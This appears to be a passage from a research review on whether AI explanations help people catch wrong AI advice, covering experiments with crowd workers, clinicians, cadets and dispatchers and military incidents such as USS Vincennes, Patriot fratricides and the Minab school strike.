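| People with recommendation, confidence and highlighted words | 88% |

People and AI together did better than either alone, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. In general, they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Better explanations probably would not have helped, because highlights that one of the researchers chose by hand did not significantly improve accuracy either.

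Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a review, participants who saw the words behind its recommendation were about 5 per cent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these particular reviews correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

Clinicians had similar difficulty with wrong advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely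 in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray as explanations. Without AI predictions, clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points before rounding, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

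### Making people think first

Explanations may fail because people do not examine them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people instead form a general impression of how good the AI is and apply it to each case. The mere presence of an explanation can then increase acceptance by making the AI look competent.

One experiment used cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision to make the person think. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One group had no AI. Two groups saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, and one of these also saw its confidence whenever it was unsure. Of the other three groups, one had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, one had to click a button to see it, and one had to submit their own answer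 first.

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation straight away, but participants still accepted some wrong suggestions on meals they would have judged correctly on their own. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A call centre that chose its software by asking dispatchers which version they liked could therefore easily reject the safest one.

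The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the average could improve even if some staff changed little. Not every version would suit a dispatch room. A dispatcher should not have to wait 30 seconds during a cardiac arrest, but she might have time to record her own judgement before the tool shows its estimate.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models write explanations that are much easier to read than a list of scores, but their fluency may persuade people to accept wrong answers. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Some participants saw only predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others also saw an explanation that the researchers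 had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

The explanations increased reliance without significantly changing accuracy. Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase. Persuasive ones had a similar effect that fell just short of statistical significance, and those meant to be extremely persuasive had a weaker effect, which may be because they were unconvincing. Further analysis suggested that the explanations increased people's acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. A supplier therefore cannot solve this problem just by telling the model to use neutral language.

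The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared. About 23 per cent of participants who saw one of the two persuasive versions were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31 per cent of the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources had a different effect from explanations. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no style questions on obscure facts and was given a language model's answers, which were right half the time. The researchers varied whether the model's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

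| Shown with the model's answer | Participants' accuracy when the model was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more, whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, which is what an aid to human control should do. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

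However, most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the model was wrong and sources were available, people who opened at least one were right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who opened none. Those who opened a source also took about twice as long to answer. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more often. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources language models cite.

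In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. The 208 participants read eight claims from fact-checking websites and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and a control group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

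Almost two-thirds of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and only three opened none. Neither type of explanation significantly changed how often participants used the AI's verdict. They used wrong verdicts 35.5 per cent of the time without an explanation, 39.5 per cent with reasons for the verdict and 32.1 per cent with reasons for the AI's certainty.

Fewer participants opened all the evidence when they were given explanations (55 to 57 per cent, compared with 83 per cent in the control group). Warren and colleagues see this as a sign that the explanation often gave people enough to decide. They may be right, but these participants became no better at rejecting wrong verdicts.

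### What the studies show together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 74 studies in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations made no clear difference. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on rules or important inputs often helped no more than the AI's prediction alone.

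In the review by Raees and Papangelis, explanations and other measures meant to improve appropriate reliance had more mixed results. Seven studies showed a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no clear effect.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies and suggest a reason for the poor results. Only ten of the studies included groups who were told the right answer after each decision. Without this feedback, participants have little chance to learn when an AI's explanation is a sign that the AI may be wrong.

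| Groups that saw explanations | Number of results | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The differences are in standard deviations. The result with feedback is promising but uncertain, because the interval includes zero and none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random. Studies that gave feedback may therefore have differed in other ways, although the result kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the factors in the original meta-analysis.

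It is also unclear whether the explanations caused the improvement. Bansal et al. and Marusich et al. both told participants after each decision whether they had been right, and explanations did not improve accuracy over advice alone in either experiment. The feedback may have helped people use the AI without making the explanations useful.

A dispatch centre could give its staff this kind of feedback by telling them which patients turned out to have had a cardiac arrest. They would learn slowly, though, because arrests are so rare among emergency calls that each dispatcher would seldom see the tool miss one.

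### When checking costs less than solving

An explanation might help mainly when it lets a person check an answer with less effort than it would take to solve the problem afresh. In a simplified version of this hypothesis, the advice is wrong with probability *q*, a person would give up *B* seconds to avoid one error, checking takes *C* seconds and solving takes *S* seconds. Checking and solving both reveal every error. The person will then spend at most *qB* seconds on each case, and the explanation prevents errors only if

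$$C<qB<S$$

Suppose the AI is wrong in one case in five and a person would give up 60 seconds to avoid an error. She will then spend up to 12 seconds per case. If solving the case herself takes 40 seconds and checking the advice with an explanation takes 5, she accepts the advice when there is no explanation and checks it when there is one. If checking takes 15 seconds, she accepts the advice either way. If solving takes only 10 seconds, she would solve the case herself without an explanation, so providing one may save her time but will not prevent any errors.

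The same calculation shows why a better AI may get less scrutiny. If the AI is wrong only once in 100 cases, she will spend no more than 0.6 seconds per case, and even the five-second check takes too long.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. If the AI draws its route, a person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which in a large maze is much easier than searching for the exit. As the hypothesis predicts, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard. Over-reliance rose when the explanation was harder to understand and fell when a correct answer earned a larger bonus. People were also willing to give up money for an AI whose explanations were easier to understand, which suggests that they weigh the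 effort.

Several of the other results fit this account. People still have to read the review when words are highlighted, and clinicians still have to interpret the X-ray when they are given a heat map. Participants can easily check the apartment model's sum, but this only confirms that the model added correctly. To judge the price, they still have to know what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom apartment.

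Results for explanations that contradict themselves also fit this account well. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one wrong answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, followed by population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader can spot the mistake with a rough division. When the model was wrong, participants were right 30.3 per cent of the time if the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7 per cent if it was consistent. But the contradictions arose by chance, in three of the twelve wrong explanations, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

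The meal experiment fits less well. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and participants could compare the list with the photograph in a few seconds. Yet people who saw the explanation immediately relied on wrong suggestions more than people who had to wait for it or give their own answer first. Even a quick check may not help people who habitually accept advice.

The fact-checking experiment also fits the hypothesis poorly. The explanations summarised the evidence and were quicker to read than the documents, but they did not help people reject wrong verdicts. One likely reason is that the same AI wrote both the summary and the verdict. If it misread a document, both could contain the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it.

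A useful check must therefore be easy to make and independent of the AI. The dispatcher has such a check when the caller can put a hand on the patient's chest to feel for breathing, because the evidence then comes from the patient. A display reading "this warning depends on the report of abnormal breathing" would direct her to that check. None of these experiments tested such a display, so we can only predict that it would help in a real call.

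### Crowd workers, low stakes and artificial errors

Most of these experiments recruited people online and paid them a few dollars. Such participants may pay little attention to the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. For some participants, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation. Of those who saw it, 87 per cent did not follow the instruction. In 44.8 per cent of all decisions, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

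The results suggest that the participants were not just careless. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent after they saw the AI's advice, and those who made their final choice in under two seconds were right more often than those who took over 20, though the slow decisions may have been the hard ones. In every case with the hidden instruction, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice, so the participant had little reason to read on. A dispatcher with other calls waiting might also stop reading once the AI agreed.

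Participants also had little financial reason to check the AI's answers. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correctly judged review, and the AI was wrong on eight of the 50. Compared with accepting every answer, catching all eight errors would earn a participant only 40 cents more, plus a dollar for scoring above 95 per cent. The clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues had relevant training, but their mistakes could not harm a patient.

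Higher stakes do not necessarily make people better at catching an AI's errors. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures. One group expected a bonus of up to £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The other expected up to £4.50, with a stricter accuracy requirement, and read that the disease was life-threatening. The higher-stakes group took longer over decisions with AI advice but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

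This seems to contradict the maze result, where a larger bonus reduced over-reliance. The results may differ because the AI in this experiment gave no explanation, so people who wanted to be careful had no easier way to check its diagnosis. However, the sample was small, and both groups gave the task the same median importance rating, so it is uncertain how real the higher stakes felt to participants.

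The display that looks best in an experiment can depend on how often the advice is wrong. Kim and colleagues made the model wrong half the time, which gave them many errors to study. Their figures can be reweighted for a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, assuming people would respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

| Shown with the answer | Overall accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | If it is right 90% of the time |
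|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources alone are best until the model's accuracy reaches about 57 per cent, above which it is better to add an explanation. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore add the explanation for almost any model worth buying, even though it makes people worse at catching errors.

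The assumption behind the last column is probably too optimistic. Participants did not learn how often the model was wrong. People who had used a reliable tool for months would have less reason to check each answer, so their accuracy on its rare mistakes could be lower than any measured in these experiments.

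## Experiments with military and emergency personnel

Most participants in the experiments on explanations had little training in the task and lost almost nothing by getting it wrong. Soldiers and dispatchers are trained to make their decisions and are accountable for them, which might make them examine a machine's advice more closely, but they are also short of time, which might make them examine it less. Researchers have tested how such people respond to advice in experiments with Israeli military personnel, American cadets, Australian cadets and emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen. Only the Israeli study gave participants anything like an explanation, and only the Copenhagen study took place at work.

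### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system for military targeting and asked participants whether they would approve particular strikes. Some participants received information from the system and others from human intelligence officers. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from the officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the gap.

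Legal and ethical writers on these systems have often predicted instead that people would approve whatever the software proposed. Shereshevsky objects that they frequently assume this without evidence and overlook research in which people distrust machines when the stakes are high.

It is much less clear whether the distrust led to better decisions. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), and Shereshevsky's summary both report willingness to approve strikes, but neither mentions a correct answer for each strike or an accuracy score. Suppose that personnel approve 60 of 100 proposed strikes on an officer's advice and 50 on the system's. These approval rates would be the same whether the ten strikes they approve only on the officer's advice were unlawful, in which case their distrust of the system saved lives, or lawful and necessary, in which case they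 showed algorithm aversion.

The finding of no automation bias has the same limit, because counting how often people follow a system when it is wrong requires knowing when it is wrong. Personnel in the experiments deferred less to the software than to a colleague, but they may have deferred too much to both. A reader commenting on Schneier's post wrote that approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. If that summary is accurate, approval depended partly on factors irrelevant to whether a target is lawful.

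The same comment describes the extra detail as three points of source data shown with each strike in the second experiment. These would be evidence about the target, more like the links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues than an explanation of how the software reached its output. Those links helped people reject wrong answers, so source data might help a commander too. But a list of data does not show which items determined the output or what the system left out. And if only the second experiment included the list, estimating its effect requires comparing two experiments whose participants may have differed in other ways.

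According to the abstract, explainable features made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. This may be true, but a smaller gap between machine and human advice is weak evidence for it, because a persuasive display that made people approve every recommendation would also close the gap.

### Telling users how well a system was tested

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a task with right answers to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. One hypothesis, Defense One (2026) reported, was that the pressures of battle would make military users more inclined to trust faulty outputs.

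Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice aircraft with feedback, they classified ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The first five were easier. In some of the harder ones, the researchers hid one of the three features completely, so nobody could work out the answer from the picture.

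In each round, participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or was still being tested and trained. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

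The statement about testing is a very short form of assurance and does not explain anything about any particular aircraft. The table shows how often participants changed their answer after receiving advice.

| Advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| From an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser, and hardly cared whether it was a machine or a person. The young, educated public showed no significant response to either. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, without explaining the difference. Cadets switched much less often on either count.)

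Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system. In this experiment, though, well-tested advice was as likely to be wrong as untested advice, so the statement about testing did not indicate accuracy, and the cadets had no way to check it. If a supplier could put "extensively tested" on the dispatch tool's screen without having to prove it, dispatchers who behaved like these cadets would follow a bad tool more often.

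The words "under these conditions" also matter, because a true statement about tests in Copenhagen could mislead a dispatcher in Glasgow. A more useful statement would specify the language, callers and staff in the tests, and how often the tool was wrong.

People outside the military also respond to testing. Horowitz and Kahn had previously run the same experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the 702. In the full sample, people did switch significantly more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested.

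### How often the cadets followed wrong advice

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier aircraft, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3 per cent of cadets' decisions followed it, compared with 18.2 per cent of the public's. These figures adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The paper also reports 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

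Kahn and colleagues report far more algorithm aversion than automation bias, with aversion rates of 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These rates probably don't measure how often people rejected correct advice, although they are meant to. The 236 cadets completed five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, which gives about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and to treat cadets who kept a correct answer in those rounds as having rejected correct advice.

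The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. The public identified 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so part of the public's apparent gullibility could be a lack of skill or effort. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill.

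The two samples were also surveyed three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still works, because identifying aircraft needs no knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has not changed much. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must come from the later date. The cadets were also all at one American institution, 72 per cent of them were men (compared with 43 per cent of the public), and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Their training may well have helped, but the experiment cannot establish this because it did not assign training at random.

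### Labels on a video feed

Vision AI draws a box round an object in a soldier's video feed and labels it, for example as a vehicle or a person. The label could easily affect whether the soldier fires, even though it doesn't recommend anything. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the military use of vision AI as increasing.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested this question in 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each participant controlled a simulated remote weapon and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In one series, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera and approached a friendly soldier. In the other, a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. Participants could click the mouse to shoot only after positively identifying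 hostile intent, so every clip had a correct decision under the rules of engagement and international humanitarian law.

Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to whether participants decided correctly in any of four statistical models, which covered the two series at higher and lower resolution. Dobos and colleagues point out that this result fits neither the hope that such systems will reduce mistakes nor the fear that soldiers will obey them blindly, since both assume that soldiers pay attention to the output.

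The object in the stranger's hand mattered a great deal. For the cabin clips at higher resolution, the model's starting value is 0.84, and it adds 1.72 for a rifle or subtracts 1.72 for a camera. If these are log odds, as is usual in such models, the chance of a correct decision with the other factors at their average is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.84+1.72)}}\approx 93\%\ \text{(rifle)},\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.84-1.72)}}\approx 29\%\ \text{(camera)}$$

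If that reading is correct, participants shot the person holding the camera about 70% of the time. They badly needed a correct label in those clips, but there is no sign that they used it.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The estimated effect of a correct label in these clips is zero, with a standard error of 0.21. Within the 95 per cent interval, a correct label could change the rate of correct decisions from 29 per cent to anywhere between about 22 and 38 per cent. The upper end would mean nine more correct decisions in every hundred, which would matter a lot to people holding cameras.

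Participants also had a good reason to ignore the labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and half of the labelled scenarios had wrong labels. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning made participants sceptical, and that people may in any case prefer to rely on their own eyes rather than a new technology, even when they believe the technology is probably right. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because everyone received the warning. It would have helped to compare a group told that the labels were wrong half the time with a group told that they were wrong once in 100 times.

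### Alerts in a working dispatch room

The Copenhagen trial by Blomberg and colleagues had an advantage over all of these experiments, because its dispatchers were handling real emergencies. When the software identified a possible cardiac arrest, the trial randomized whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers who did not see one followed their normal procedures.

| | Alert shown | Alert withheld |
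|---|---|---|
| Calls the software flagged | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95 per cent interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alerts may have helped a little. They could not have helped much, because dispatchers who saw no alert missed only 32 of the 336 arrests.

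Across all the calls in the comparison, the software detected 85.0 per cent of arrests, while dispatchers without alerts recognised 77.5 per cent. But on the calls that the software flagged, dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 per cent, so the software apparently did best on the arrests that dispatchers were likely to recognise anyway. An alert is most useful when the software and the dispatcher make different mistakes, and the software's overall accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

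Dispatchers who saw the alert still failed to recognise 22 arrests, but these apparent cases of under-reliance may have been reasonable responses to an alert that was usually a false alarm. Of the 2,581 calls with an alert, 2,263 were not confirmed arrests, about seven for every confirmed one. A dispatcher who had learned this would reasonably treat an alert as a reason to ask another question, and a frightened caller might sometimes give a misleading answer.

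The trial did not show whether explanations would have prevented some of the 22 misses, because the alerts came without reasons. An explanation would have needed to help dispatchers pick out the one real cardiac arrest among eight alerts. If it had only made them trust every alert, they would have sent many more ambulances to people who did not need them, possibly delaying help for someone who did.

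### Why some people resist advice and others follow it

These studies disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. The Israeli study found aversion by comparing advice from a machine with advice from people. By that measure, the West Point cadets showed no aversion, since they switched about as often for an AI as for a human analyst.

The remaining difference could be due to the stakes. The cadets were identifying aircraft, while the Israeli personnel were deciding whether to approve an attack. The Israeli personnel distrusted the system most when they expected high collateral damage. People may accept a machine's help identifying an object but still want a human officer to share responsibility for killing people.

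However, high stakes do not always make people reject advice. In Johnson's experiment with an invented disease, people with more at stake accepted more wrong diagnoses. Which choice feels safer probably matters. Refusing a strike leaves things as they are, and research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. The dispatcher is in the opposite position, because ignoring an alert could leave a patient without help, while following it usually risks only a wasted journey. The same cautious person might therefore override the targeting system but follow the dispatch tool.

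The quality of the advice and the chance to check it also varied.

| Participants | How often the advice was right | How they could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli personnel | No correct answers reported | Source data, in one experiment |
| West Point cadets | About half the time | Looking at the aircraft |
| Australian cadets | In half of the labelled scenarios | Watching the video |
| Copenhagen dispatchers | About one alert in eight | Questioning the caller |

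The participants in the lower three rows all had some direct evidence of their own and would not have done well by following every piece of advice, so it is less surprising that they mostly kept to their own judgement. By contrast, the clinicians who followed a biased model had to interpret X-rays and medical records, where errors are harder to see. People seem more likely to follow wrong advice when they can't easily check it themselves, though none of these studies varied this factor on its own.

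Time pressure had no simple effect on reliance. The cadets had only seconds to identify an aircraft, yet they rarely changed their answers after seeing the advice, possibly because they had already committed to them. Asking for an independent judgement first also reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. The dispatch tool doesn't require this step, so the West Point results may understate how often a busy dispatcher would simply accept its output.

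Training is the hardest factor to isolate. Cadets know more about military equipment than the public, may take the task more seriously, and at West Point take courses on AI. To decide whether to train people to recognise aircraft or teach them how AI fails, an army would need to know which of these kinds of knowledge explains the cadets' results. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with non-commissioned officers and experienced officers, who might be more or less prone to bias than cadets. Giving some of them AI training and others more practice at the task would make these experiments even more informative.

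### What simulations leave out

None of the three military experiments could harm anyone, and the participants knew they were taking part in research. Soldiers may be more careful when they know researchers are recording their choices than they would be at the end of a long shift, or less careful because their choices can't kill anyone.

Experiments also differ from real operations in the number of decisions people make. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, so the person approving them would face a year's worth of targets every two days. An experiment with a dozen decisions can't show how people judge the fiftieth recommendation of the day, after weeks in which almost every earlier one looked sound.

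Wrong recommendations were also unrealistically common, as in many of the experiments on explanations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Researchers could test whether soldiers do the same by running much longer exercises with only a few wrong recommendations, but they would need many participants to observe enough mistakes.

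Real users also work under orders. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such a procedure could approve a bad target without being personally biased towards machines, and training that officer to be more sceptical would help little unless the procedure also changed.

Even the Copenhagen trial could not measure whether dispatchers who were used to the software became less attentive to cardiac arrests when it gave no alert. The trial randomised which alerts dispatchers saw, but there was no alert to randomise in the 15 per cent of cases where the software failed to detect an arrest. Any loss of attention would have occurred in both groups, so comparing them could not reveal it. Researchers would have to compare shifts with the tool switched on to shifts with it switched off.

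## What incidents and field studies show

Simulations leave out rare, fatal mistakes. Accident investigators study those mistakes, sometimes with recordings of what the operators' equipment showed, but can seldom tell how common such mistakes are. Researchers can better estimate how often mistakes happen by using the records of a working call centre or hospital, where the same staff and software handled thousands of cases.

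### The airliner over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and displays, had tracked the airliner accurately, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). But the crew described the plane to their commanding officer, Captain Rogers, as a fighter preparing to attack.

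| | What the crew told the captain | What the investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| Type | An F-14 fighter | The ship's main radar system held only a code that civilian aircraft also use |
| Altitude | Falling fast | Rising, and above 13,000 feet when he fired |
| Route | Had turned off its route to attack | Inside a 20-mile-wide civilian corridor, 3 or 4 miles from the centre line |

The F-14 label came from a radio query, which aircraft answer with a code. An operator received a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed the query at the airfield as the airliner took off, and the equipment did not follow the target unless he adjusted it by hand, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He received the code only once, but he announced an F-14, the crew entered that label into Aegis, and only one officer suggested that the aircraft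 might be commercial.

The false altitude reports are harder to explain. The crewman who kept reporting a descent had a small read-out at his station that would have shown a steady climb. The captain's adviser on air defence had one in front of him too, but passed the reports on without looking at it. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that data meant nothing to him at that moment. Two medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress are already sure what is happening and reject information that doesn't fit.

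Rogers was busy fighting Iranian gunboats and relied on his officers to read the numbers. The large screens he watched could not show altitude in real time. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and his decision to fire. He knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and had less than a minute left when the aircraft came within ten miles.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, thought it may have been pivotal and censured the adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still flying towards the ship and ignoring its warnings. The censure was dropped after Crowe's review. Crowe still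 wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the defence secretary announced changes to the displays, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) attributes the case to automation bias, saying that Aegis mislabelled the airliner and the crew deferred to it. That does not fit the investigation, which showed that a crew member made the identification and that the crew overrode Aegis's correct altitude data without reading it. Crootof's account still has some merit, because Crist noted that the label became an authoritative identification once someone entered it. An officer looking at the screen probably saw no difference between a colleague's guess and something the system had established.

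Aegis showed the altitude as a number on a small display. An explanation of how the system worked would hardly have helped, because there was no complicated reasoning behind the number. An arrow on the large display showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would have been more useful.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait

The crews of American Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake in 2003. Patriot is an air and missile defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

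The British Ministry of Defence (2004) published its inquiry into the first loss as *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew thought they were the target. The Tornado did not answer an identification query, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew could see little of the wider air picture, because the battery was operating without its full communications equipment, and they had about a minute to decide.

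The inquiry criticised the classification rules, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had. It also found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Suppose the screen had shown the reasons for its classification as "descending fast towards this battery, no identification reply". That explanation would have been faithful, but it would also fit a friendly aircraft coming in to land with broken equipment. The crew might have seen this if they had known about returning flights and had longer than a minute. An engineer reading the classification rules before the war could have seen it without time pressure.

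In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for more operator involvement and for changes to software, displays and training to allow it. On the Vincennes, trust in the altitude read-out might have saved the airliner, so simply telling operators to trust the machine less would have been the wrong lesson there.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, while Iranian state media settled on 168. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the research group Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and puts the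 total between 157 and 168.

The Pentagon had not published its investigation when officials involved in it described it anonymously to Bloomberg in September. The Los Angeles Times also ran the Bloomberg article, as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In October, Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. The account of the investigation's findings below therefore relies on unnamed officials.

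The school building was once part of the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that the wall separating them was built some time between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The American database used to inform targeting still listed the building as a Guard facility.

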